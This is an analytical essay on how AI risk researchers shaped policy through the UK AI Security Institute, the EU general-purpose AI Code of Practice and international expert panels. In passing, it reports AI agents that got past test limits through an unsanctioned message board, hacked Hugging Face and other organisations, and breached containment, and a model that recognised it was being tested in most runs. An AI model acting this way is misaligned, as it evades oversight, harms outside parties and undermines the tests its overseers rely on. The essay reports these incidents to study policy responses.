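Officials seldom describe the advice they gave, so Irving's account is valuable, but he has reasons to think well of the institute. In his farewell essay, he calls the post his favourite job to date and invites experienced researchers to apply for it. He will go on advising the institute and is starting a nonprofit in the same field. The essay is therefore unlikely to dwell on any advice that ministers ignored.

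He says in general terms that he saw many cases of technical research informing "key policy choices", much of it out of public view. He writes of that hidden part, "I assure you it is happening". Readers cannot check this, but confidentiality rules limit what a departing official can reveal, so the vagueness is not suspicious in itself.

Other passages are more persuasive because they do not help his case. He concedes that people disagree widely about whether loss of control, the danger he joined the government to work on, is plausible. He says none of his planned lines of research is all that likely to succeed, and that he was wrong to assume most safety work belonged inside AI companies. He also claims only to have checked details at Seoul, and since someone set on exaggerating would have claimed more, this deserves more trust than his larger claim about policy.

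At first he spent about 80% of his technical advising time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end he was spreading 80% of that time across most of the institute's research teams. This is good evidence that he had influence within the institute, but not that he influenced ministers.

Irving writes that the range of useful things governments could do about AI seemed to contract after he joined the institute and recently "expanded enormously". He was giving advice as a senior scientist there in both periods, so if the range did shrink and then grow, something outside the institute must account for much of the change. This is evidence against a simple story of growing influence.

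### From safety to security

In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and announced a new team on criminal misuse. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice president, JD Vance, had derided "hand-wringing about safety". Many observers concluded that Britain was trying to please Washington and that the AI risk researchers had lost influence.

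If they had lost, the institute's work on loss of control should have shrunk, but it did not disappear from the documents. On 24 February, Kyle's department told the Commons that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and cited the international report on AI safety that Bengio had led (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Kyle used almost the same words in a letter about the change. In May, techUK (2025), a trade association, described a research agenda that still included models' autonomous behaviour.

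Security was also already part of the institute's remit. The government had written in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that "Both AI safety and security are in scope", and GCHQ's director had earlier sat on the taskforce's advisory board. The institute dropped "Safety" from its name but kept AI risk researchers' main topic. The change most clearly hurt the study of bias, which many critics of AI risk research had wanted governments to put first.

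It is harder to say whether the researchers were the reason loss of control survived as a topic. Bengio and others had warned about it for years, and the warning appears in a ministerial statement after the change of name, but the steps in between are undocumented. There is no public memo in which anyone at the institute argued for keeping the topic, and no draft from which someone had removed it. The sentence citing Bengio's report probably came from an official in or near the institute, because a minister's office would have gone there for a paragraph on the subject, but the official may only have been repeating settled policy.

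A comparison with the United States offers slight evidence that the researchers had influence. The US centre also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025 and kept testing models. But NIST's list of the centre's tasks gives cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons as examples of risk, while the British documents continued to mention loss of control. AI risk researchers held top scientific posts in London throughout, which may account for the difference, but the two countries also had very different governments, and that alone could explain it.

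### The November 2026 letter and Burnham's statement

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter. The next day he read out parts of it to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the MPs who chair other committees. His office issued a statement at 3.14 that afternoon and the letter ten minutes later.

The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They said the possibility of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement, had come "a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They said they were unsure how far it would go.

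According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog's summary, Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work, and people looked at about 50 of them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of runs, even though the institute had tried to disguise the tests. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported the institute's findings on cyberattacks, which were that the length of cyber task AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then had improved faster still.

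The table compares the points quoted or summarised from the letter with the statement in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

| Point | Letter, as quoted or summarised | Prime minister's written statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI could build its successors without human involvement | Yes | Yes, as the main warning |
| Abilities could advance faster than control over them | Yes, but "highly uncertain" | Yes, with less hedging |
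| No reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much stronger models | Yes | No |
| Figures on monitoring and on models recognising tests | Yes | No |
| Growth in AI's cyber abilities | Yes, with doubling times | An attack on a ministry, but no doubling times |
| "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, with four guardrails | Not reported | Yes |
| Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham | Not reported | Yes |
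| Legal power for the institute to demand models | Not reported | No |

The four guardrails are that people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, that independent experts can check their work, and that the public can be confident AI is a force for good. The Straits Times and ai-monitor report the letter's findings, but neither mentions a request for any of these. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, an explainer on AI building AI published the same day, does discuss measures developers could take and evidence that would help governments and the public keep track. Burnham's guardrail on openness is close to the primer's discussion of evidence. The compact and the Cabinet committee look more like the work of his own office.

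So Burnham adopted the diagnosis, dropped most of the evidence for it, and added a political programme. He also sounded more certain than the directors, who wrote that they "remain highly uncertain". He read that phrase out to the committee, but in the written statement he said the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

The letter was more likely the public justification for a decision that was already well advanced than the reason Burnham changed his mind. He had telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November, the day before the letter was dated. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Byrne's question to the prime minister starts from Burnham's earlier promise to put AI at the centre of his G20 plans. The Budget had also already set aside £500 million for testing frontier models and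 for cyber defences, and an international compact and a new Cabinet committee take longer than a night to design.

Earlier advice from the institute may still have helped to produce that decision. Just before Burnham took office, Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself, so something changed between July and November. Burnham had moved the institute to the Cabinet Office in July, which gave its directors more direct access to him. His office said his view that AI might soon improve itself came from conversations with the institute and with the heads of the companies.

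But much else had happened. Onwurah wrote in her letter that in July several OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board to get past the limits of a test, and had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would threaten human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, and MPs questioned Burnham about the danger. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees gave evidence in Parliament on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). In the week before the letter, a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it.

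Byrne, who chairs that committee, offers a rival explanation. He says a report the committee had published a fortnight earlier set out many of the principles that Burnham adopted. Politicians like to claim credit, but anyone can check the report's date and compare its text with Burnham's. Even if the two match, the institute could have influenced both, since it had given evidence to the committee in October.

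The best sign of the institute's influence is the subject of the warning. Burnham talked about AI building AI, and explained recursive self-improvement in terms very close to the letter's. If he had been reacting only to the attack on the ministry, he would have talked about hackers. But Byrne had asked him about AI improving AI, and the company heads had presumably discussed it with him on the Saturday. A briefing from September or October in which the institute proposed the compact, or pressed the subject on a reluctant Downing Street, would largely settle whether the institute influenced him.

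Burnham's office has promised that the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. These standards will provide a better test of the institute's influence. If Britain keeps them in its negotiating position when companies or the White House object, the institute will have influenced an aim of government policy, and readers will be able to see this in the published drafts.

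### Concern among officials from other backgrounds

Haas's theory predicts that specialists in government will pass their view of a problem to colleagues who do not share their training. The November letter fits this prediction. The two directors who signed it had not come from research on catastrophic risk, yet they warned the prime minister about loss of control.

The path from the institute's tests to two ministers is easier to trace. In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Mythos, which could find security flaws in every major operating system. The science secretary and the security minister then warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). As Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses* notes, they cited the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than earlier models. This supports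 Irving's remark that the Mythos results were widely taken up in government. But most of this influence is expertise supply, because ministers have worried about cyberattacks for decades and a team of security engineers with no opinion on human extinction could have run the same tests.

Concern about loss of control is harder to explain without AI risk researchers, at least in the early years. By November 2026 a minister could pick it up from the news, but in February 2025, before any incident like the one at Hugging Face, Kyle's department told Parliament that models themselves might be a source of danger, and it cited an AI risk researcher as its authority. That obscure statement is therefore better evidence that the idea had spread from researchers than Burnham's more prominent one. It does not show what Kyle believed, since ministers sign much that officials write.

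The concern seems to have lasted better among officials than among politicians. Burnham's team arrived with other priorities, even though two prime ministers before him had employed advisers on AI. Ilott and Burnikell were there throughout. On Haas's account, this kind of continuity is how a view outlasts the people who introduced it. A sceptic would reply that Ilott and Burnikell have a reason to find the government's estimate of the danger convincing, because their jobs have grown along with it.

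### No power to compel, and no AI bill

None of this has given the AI Security Institute a legal right to examine a model. Its testing before release rests on an agreement that companies and governments reached at Bletchley in 2023. Early on, the institute reported "real engagement" from the leading companies, and it gained valuable access. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of a handful of organisations to have had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release.

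Three months later, the institute had to work without Anthropic's latest model. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Burnham about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld the model. This was during the 17-day interruption that the White House had requested, and ministers in London had no legal means of overriding the request.

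Dependence on companies' goodwill may also affect what the institute advises. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. Staff who openly pressed for compulsory testing would be asking for powers over companies whose cooperation they still need. They might argue for it in private, or they might have learned not to raise it at all.

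A law would remove this problem. The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. By early December 2026, the government had not introduced such a bill.

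This is probably the most important evidence against strong influence in Britain. Leung, an AI risk researcher, advised the prime minister in Downing Street for 13 months, yet the government made no visible progress on a bill it had promised before she arrived. Her advice on the bill is not public. She may have pressed for it and lost, or she may have thought that a badly timed law would lose the institute its access. The government had other reasons to wait, including its wish for American investment and its fear of offending President Trump. Whatever the reason, her appointment did not secure the one measure that would have ended the institute's dependence on the companies.

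Members of Parliament have kept asking about legislation. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* called the law on AI "patchy and confused" and urged immediate action, mostly because of discrimination, privacy and the lack of redress for people harmed by AI. That month, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face incident. If a bill does come, AI risk researchers will share the credit with MPs who wanted it for quite different reasons.

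Parliament also has less access to the institute than ministers do. In September, the Business and Trade Committee complained in a letter to de Zoete that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute's staff did appear before MPs in October.

The only bill in Burnham's November statement was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services and data centres report serious attacks within 24 hours but does not cover model testing. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI law. G20 agreements do not bind companies, so even if every leader signed the Manchester Compact in 2027, a developer could still refuse to give the institute a model unless Parliament had also legislated.

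## The European Union: comparing what experts drafted with what was adopted

The EU offers better evidence of what advisers changed than Britain, where the relevant drafts are mostly secret. Between November 2024 and July 2025, outside experts wrote a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission published the successive versions. Readers can therefore compare the experts' first proposals with what the Commission finally accepted.

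### The AI Office's safety and scientific posts

The experts came from outside the AI Office, which struggled to fill its own senior posts. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the safety unit had lacked a head since the office opened in June 2024. Delescluse, who took the post in December 2025, had two decades of experience in digital policy rather than in AI risk research.

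The search for a lead scientific adviser took longer. According to the job advert quoted by Euronews (2025), the adviser would be in charge of the scientific approach to general-purpose AI across the whole office, with a focus on testing models. The post was still vacant in May 2025. The headline of MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* suggests that the Commission then looked for candidates among its own staff, but it still had not filled the post in December.

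It eventually chose an outsider, the verification and control professor Alessandro Abate. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* links the appointment to the start of enforcement, which suggests he was appointed in 2026. Abate works on ways to check that systems with an element of chance, including autonomous machines, behave as intended. That is safety research in a broad sense, but Abate is not known for warning that AI could cause a catastrophe.

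Neither job has a public shortlist, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission passed over AI risk researchers. The long vacancies suggest that it was in no hurry to hire them. Neither appointee could have shaped the Code from these posts, because the final text came out in July 2025, before they started.

### The experts who held the pen

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, these are models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers to test these models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Act leaves unclear what assessing and mitigating those risks means in practice. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail. Companies that follow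 it can use it as evidence that they comply with the Act, but not as conclusive proof.

The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code in four working groups. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, which included having no financial interests, and sought a mix of genders and countries. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote each draft and decided which comments to accept, while the AI Office gave organisational help and legal advice. The Commission and a board of member states then judged whether the finished Code was adequate.

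The chairs therefore had more control over wording than most advisers do, but they could not bring the text into force. The limits of their position showed in the December draft, where the AI Office warned in a note that the list of systemic risks "might ultimately be better placed" in the office's own guidelines.

Nine of the 13 wrote the part on systemic risk. The table applies the strict rule (published research on catastrophic risk or its prevention) and the middle rule (full-time work on AI safety, risk or governance) used earlier to count appointees. The entries for Bengio and Schaake rely on BABL AI's *EU AI Office Kicks Off Development of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and the others rely on public biographies.

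| Person | Role | Background | Strict | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Samwald | Chair, risk assessment | AI in medicine, Medical University of Vienna | No | No |
| Marta Ziosi | Vice-chair, risk assessment | AI governance researcher, Oxford | No | Yes |
| Alexander Zacherl | Vice-chair, risk assessment | Designer; DeepMind, then the UK institute | No | Yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, technical mitigation | Machine learning professor, Montreal | Yes | No |
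| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, technical mitigation | Founder of KIRA, an AI policy centre in Berlin | Yes | Yes |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair, technical mitigation | Cambridge doctoral student; British government adviser who helped set up the UK institute | No | Yes |
| Marietje Schaake | Chair, governance | Former member of the European Parliament; digital rights policy | No | No |
| Anka Reuel | Vice-chair, governance | Stanford doctoral student in AI governance | Arguable | Yes |
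| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, governance | Head of policy research, Centre for the Governance of AI | Yes | Yes |

Reuel is an arguable case because she had co-written a study of how language models escalate simulated wars. All six vice-chairs meet the middle rule but none of the three chairs does, so counting only chairs would miss most of the specialists. Zacherl and Rajkumar had also helped to build the UK institute, so some of what it learned probably reached Brussels through former staff.

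### The list of systemic risks

The table compares the four versions on the three provisions discussed below.

| Provision | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must address | Six, including loss of control and discrimination | Five | Four, without discrimination | The same four |
| Outside assessment before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only under certain conditions | Required, with exemptions for in-house expertise or a "similarly safe" model | Required, with two exemptions |
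| Incident reports | Serious incidents and near-misses | Serious incidents; near-misses encouraged | Serious incidents, with some duty on near-misses | Serious incidents; near-misses only as supporting data |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of models to automate AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. In December the chairs moved automated AI research into a broader item called "loss of human oversight". They also explained that they had chosen the risks by considering, among other things, whether each was recognised in major international documents. One of their four examples was the interim international report on AI safety. Bengio had chaired that report and Privitera had been its lead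 writer, so two of the drafters were partly relying on their own earlier work.

By March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Seven members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act objected in a letter that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", as reported in Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Civil society groups argued in a joint letter, published by CDT (2025), that leaving such risks off the main list while including loss of control could mislead companies about their duties under the Act.

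Industry wanted an even shorter main list. An unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked the chairs to move harmful manipulation to the optional risks, but did not ask them to remove loss of control. It argued that manipulation depends largely on how a company builds a product around a model, and is therefore hard to measure in the model alone.

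The final Code kept manipulation as a risk. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* lists four risks that companies must manage by default: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have much more discretion over these. Rights groups therefore recovered only part of what they had lost since December.

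### Outside assessment of models

In November the chairs proposed that companies ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" by the AI Office or other suitable evaluators before releasing a model. They asked readers when such testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive.

According to a note in the December draft, companies replied that there were too few qualified assessors and feared the rule would become a system of pre-approval. Other participants wanted compulsory testing. The chairs gave the companies much of what they wanted. A company would not need outside assessors for a particular risk if it could show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market and it had the expertise to do the work itself. If it searched in good faith and found nobody suitable, it could rely on its own assessment and explain why. It could also reject the assessors' recommendations.

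The March draft was harder to interpret. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to excuse themselves from outside assessment. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group, complained that the draft weakened the requirements for outside evaluation and left significant room for exemptions, for instance where a model was "similarly safe" to another. The two groups may have been comparing it with different earlier drafts, since the November text had listed no exemptions.

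The two sides then asked for opposite changes. The paper in the German register proposed making outside assessment optional, since the Act lets companies test models internally or externally. interface, a European think tank, wanted it to be the default, with an exemption only if a company had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, reported in its own entry in the German register that it was lobbying for compulsory tests by independent third parties. AI risk researchers therefore had allies pressing the same point from outside.

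The final version is closer to what interface wanted. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent evaluators must test a model unless it is similarly safe to one that already complies with the Code, or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. Outside evaluation thus became the rule, and companies had to justify exceptions. But for a model that closely resembles an older one, the result may be much the same as under the December draft.

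### Incident reporting

The November draft would have made companies report near-misses as well as serious incidents. A month later, the chairs only encouraged them to report near-misses. The chairs said they made the change because the first draft had been inconsistent. Its main commitment mentioned only serious incidents, while near-misses appeared in a detailed measure below it.

The December draft also told companies to focus on incidents that are easier to identify, namely deaths and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, and damage to property or the environment. The chairs left out the fourth category in the Act's definition of a serious incident, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. So the drafters were giving rights less emphasis than physical harm even before discrimination was dropped from the main list of risks.

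Some duty to report near-misses must have returned by March, since the paper in the German register asked the chairs to delete it. The paper argued that the duty's scope was unclear and that the Act covers only confirmed incidents. The final Code largely met this request. *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies must promptly track, document and report serious incidents. Near-misses matter only as supporting data for those reports.

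### Industry access and the risk researchers' role

Both complaints about the process have some basis. Providers of general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs from the early rounds. The Commission took minutes and promised to share them with all participants (European Commission, 2024). Civil society groups could join the working groups and send written comments, but in March 2025 the chairs were still only planning extra workshops for them (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, Küsters warned that the influence of large American companies could result in a Code that merely legitimised their existing practices.

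The opposite complaint, that AI risk researchers wrote the rules, is true of part of the text. At least three of the nine drafters on systemic risk count as AI risk researchers under the strict rule, and seven count under either the strict or the middle rule. Loss of control, the risk most closely associated with these researchers, stayed on the list throughout, while discrimination did not.

The three provisions don't fit either complaint neatly. Of the three requests in the industry paper discussed here, the companies largely got their way on near-misses but failed to make outside assessment optional or remove manipulation from the main list. Campaigners for outside assessment did fairly well, and rights groups did worst. This is a small sample, and requests are a poor guide to what people really want. A company that expects to compromise will ask for more than it needs, so it can lose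 two requests out of three and still be satisfied. In public, however, industry groups were dissatisfied. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve associations had written that the March draft was still too cumbersome.

### What the drafts prove about influence

Comparing drafts can show when a provision entered a text and who was drafting it at the time, but not who thought of the provision. The AI Office had received 427 consultation submissions before the chairs' first draft, and any of them could have supplied an idea. The comparison also cannot show what other drafters would have done. The selection problem arises here too, since the AI Office may have chosen chairs who already agreed with its aims.

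Much of the safety chapter would have existed whoever drafted it. Article 55 already required model testing, risk mitigation, incident reports and security. The Act's introductory recitals named weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination, disinformation and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Loss of control was in the law before the chairs started work, and the industry paper contained no objection to it, so the fact that it stayed in the Code is weak evidence that their appointment mattered.

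The treatment of discrimination is more informative, because it appeared in the recitals and the first two drafts but then lost its place. The chairs may have wanted a shorter list of risks that were easier to test for, but they had already included discrimination twice. The political climate had also changed by March. A new Commission had taken office in December, and in February the American vice president had attacked AI safety rules in Paris. That same month, Britain told its institute not to focus on bias. The political climate may explain both decisions better than the preferences of nine drafters in Brussels, although AI risk researchers advised both governments.

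Outside evaluation is the best candidate for real influence by the experts. The Act did not require it and companies opposed it, but the final text made it the default. An AI Office lawyer drafting alone might have stopped at what the Act required. But the office had few testers of its own, so it may have wanted outside evaluators all along. Its comments on the chairs' drafts, particularly any from between March and July 2025, would help settle this.

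### Signatures and enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. xAI's choice fits the Ada Lovelace Institute's observation that the draft relied largely on companies' existing practices and earlier voluntary promises. AI risk researchers outside government had promoted policies with risk thresholds in 2023. Several signatories already had such policies, so their signatures are weak evidence that the Code changed what they did.

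Enforcement began slowly. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

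The AI Act's first serious test concerned AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Article 55 refers to risks from "the development" of a model as well as its sale and use, which suggests it does. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission had not yet announced any fine under these rules.

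### The scientific panel

By then the AI Office had another source of outside advice. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts serving two-year terms. The Commission had called for applicants a year earlier, but the panel did not exist for the first ten months in which companies had duties under the Act. Its members include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Charlotte Stix, according to the University of Cambridge. Both have worked on AI risk and governance for years, but AI risk researchers have less control on a panel of this size than they had over the Code.

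The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a formal warning, or "qualified alert". The Commission can then place a model in the category with extra duties even if its training used less computation than the threshold. The Commission can also do this on its own initiative, so an alert puts pressure on it and gives it a public reason to act, but no new authority. There is no public sign that the panel has sent one.

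The panel has been useful in a more ordinary way. After a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, its members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the first areas of work that the panel discussed in November 2026: methods of evaluation, cyber risk, manipulation and wider social risks, weapons, and loss of control. Apart from evaluation and wider social risks, these are the four risks on the Code's list. The chairs' classification was thus still in use more than a year after their appointments ended, although the AI Office, which helps to set the panel's priorities, had accepted it before the panel existed.

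The requests to the two companies covered every instance in which a model had breached containment, and whether the EU was affected. The near-miss rule that the chairs proposed in November 2024 might have required the companies to report many of these cases without being asked.

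## Seats on international expert panels

A seat on one of the main international panels is a weaker form of appointment than a role drafting the EU's Code. Panel members write summaries of evidence, which governments can ignore, while the Code's drafters wrote rules that companies could sign. Panel seats are also easier to study, because the panels publish their members' names and conclusions, while most of what Leung and other advisers told ministers remains private.

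### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the International AI Safety Report. The government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the procedures for the first report.

| Group | Who chooses its members | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | UK government | Decide the scope, the writers and the final wording |
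| Writing group | Chair | Draft the text |
| Senior advisers | Chair | Advise the writers |
| Expert advisory panel | Participating governments and international organisations | Comment on drafts and have dissent noted |
| Secretariat | Mainly the UK institute | Organise the work, suggest writers and coordinate edits |

The chair and secretariat try to get the nominated panel to agree, but only the chair can insist on a change, and the chair decides if the panel can't agree. Members who still object to the near-final text can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Governments have more control over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries they approve line by line. They cannot strike a sentence about loss of control from Bengio's report, and none of them has agreed to it.

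A name on the contributors' page of an international expert report shows that someone took part, but not that they accept any particular claim about catastrophe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, states that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, writers, advisers or the governments that supported it. In the first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the experts said they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major".

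Britain also has more influence over the report than its title suggests. Nine of the 14 people in the 2026 secretariat worked at the UK institute, and the other five at Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the report had a long-term international home. The report that Peter Kyle's department cited to Parliament in 2025 was therefore one that its own government had commissioned and helped to staff.

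### Which governments backed each edition

The EU, the OECD, the UN and 30 countries, including China and the United States, each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the January 2025 edition. The American nominee was Saif Khan, a Commerce Department official. Nineteen of the 33 nominees worked for a government, a state agency or an international organisation.

Seats filled by government nomination change hands when governments change. The UK government's notice listing the panel, *International AI Safety Report*, shows that by July 2025 four of the 33 seats had new holders and two were awaiting nominations. Abby Warren, a lawyer in the Commerce Department, had replaced Khan. A November update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), still listed 30 countries. The second edition, published in February 2026, listed 29, without the United States.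 Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the report.

American researchers stayed involved after the US government withdrew. The 2026 edition had writers from Stanford, Harvard, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies that reviewed drafts. The report lost official support in the country where companies build most frontier models, but it lost very little expertise.

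### The two UN bodies

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a temporary High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. It had 39 members, 20 of them women, from all the UN's regions. Guterres chose them after an open call for nominations, without a vote by member states, and they served in a personal capacity. The body finished its work in September 2024 with its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*.

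The General Assembly created its successor, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as a standing body by consensus in August 2025. The panel's *FAQ* describes how the UN chose its members. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, and Guterres recommended 40 people based on expertise, discipline, gender and geography, giving "due consideration" to nominations from member states. No more than two members could share a nationality. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, whose terms run to February 2029.

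By the UN's usual regional groups, 15 members come from Western Europe and allied countries such as the United States and Australia, ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. These counts overstate the panel's geographic spread. The biographies in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* show that at least seven work mainly for American universities or companies, though the UN lists only two as American. The member listed under Iran teaches at Carnegie Mellon, and those listed under Senegal and Latvia teach at Princeton.

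The panel's creation had passed quietly, but the United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointment of its members and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing links to a state-owned bank. Ukraine plainly regarded the expert as Russia's representative, although members are supposed to represent only themselves.

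### How many members had warned of catastrophe

To compare the three bodies, this section counts the members who signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the one-sentence extinction warning of May 2023. This test works equally well for a Kenyan official and a Canadian professor. The statement is older than all three bodies, so nobody could have signed it because of a seat. The counts are minimums because the list of signatories is long and versions of it differ.

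| Group | Who chose its members | Size | Known signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel, International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Governments and international organisations | 33 | Yi Zeng | 3% |
| Senior advisers, same edition | Bengio | 32 | Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Ya-Qin Zhang | 13% |
| Senior advisers, 2026 edition | Bengio | 24 | Vincent Conitzer, Hinton, Russell, Zhang | 17% |
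| UN Advisory Body, 2023–24 | Secretary-General | 39 | James Manyika, Mira Murati, Jaan Tallinn, Zeng | 10% |
| UN Scientific Panel, 2026 | Secretary-General, then a vote of states | 40 | Bengio | 3% |

The rule measures public concern rather than research. Manyika was a Google executive and Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer, so half of the Advisory Body's known signatories came from companies that build frontier models. The rule also leaves out specialists who never signed. Maximilian Nickel, a member of the UN panel, leads research on alignment at Meta but is not a known signatory. The rule undercounts officials too, because they often cannot sign public statements.

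Even so, the shares are lower than those in national posts. Of the twenty people who led or advised the British and American bodies, at least five (25%) had signed: Bengio, Burns, Hogarth, Irving and Leung. Among the people whom governments sent to advise on the International AI Safety Report, 3% had signed. Governments hired AI risk researchers to test models, but mostly sent officials and established academics to represent them.

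Some people served on several of these bodies, so adding up the members of each would count them more than once. Five members of the UN panel, including Bengio, had also worked on the International AI Safety Report. Zeng sat on both the UN Advisory Body and the report's nominated panel. Marietje Schaake, one of the EU Code's chairs, served on the Advisory Body and was a senior adviser to both editions of the report.

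### Why nomination and invitation mean different things

A government that nominates someone to an international body has chosen that person over other candidates. China nominated Zeng after he had signed the extinction statement, which is some evidence that his views did not deter Beijing. The nomination is weak evidence that his views appealed to Beijing, because he was also a senior professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences with experience of such bodies.

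An invitation from the chair mainly reflects the chair's judgement. Hinton and Russell became senior advisers because Bengio wanted them, and no government had to agree. The January 2025 edition had 30 writers, including the scientific lead and lead writer, and 32 senior advisers. Bengio had the power to fill all 62 posts. They all followed from the British government's single decision to appoint him, so counting each one as a further sign of official interest in AI risk would overstate that interest.

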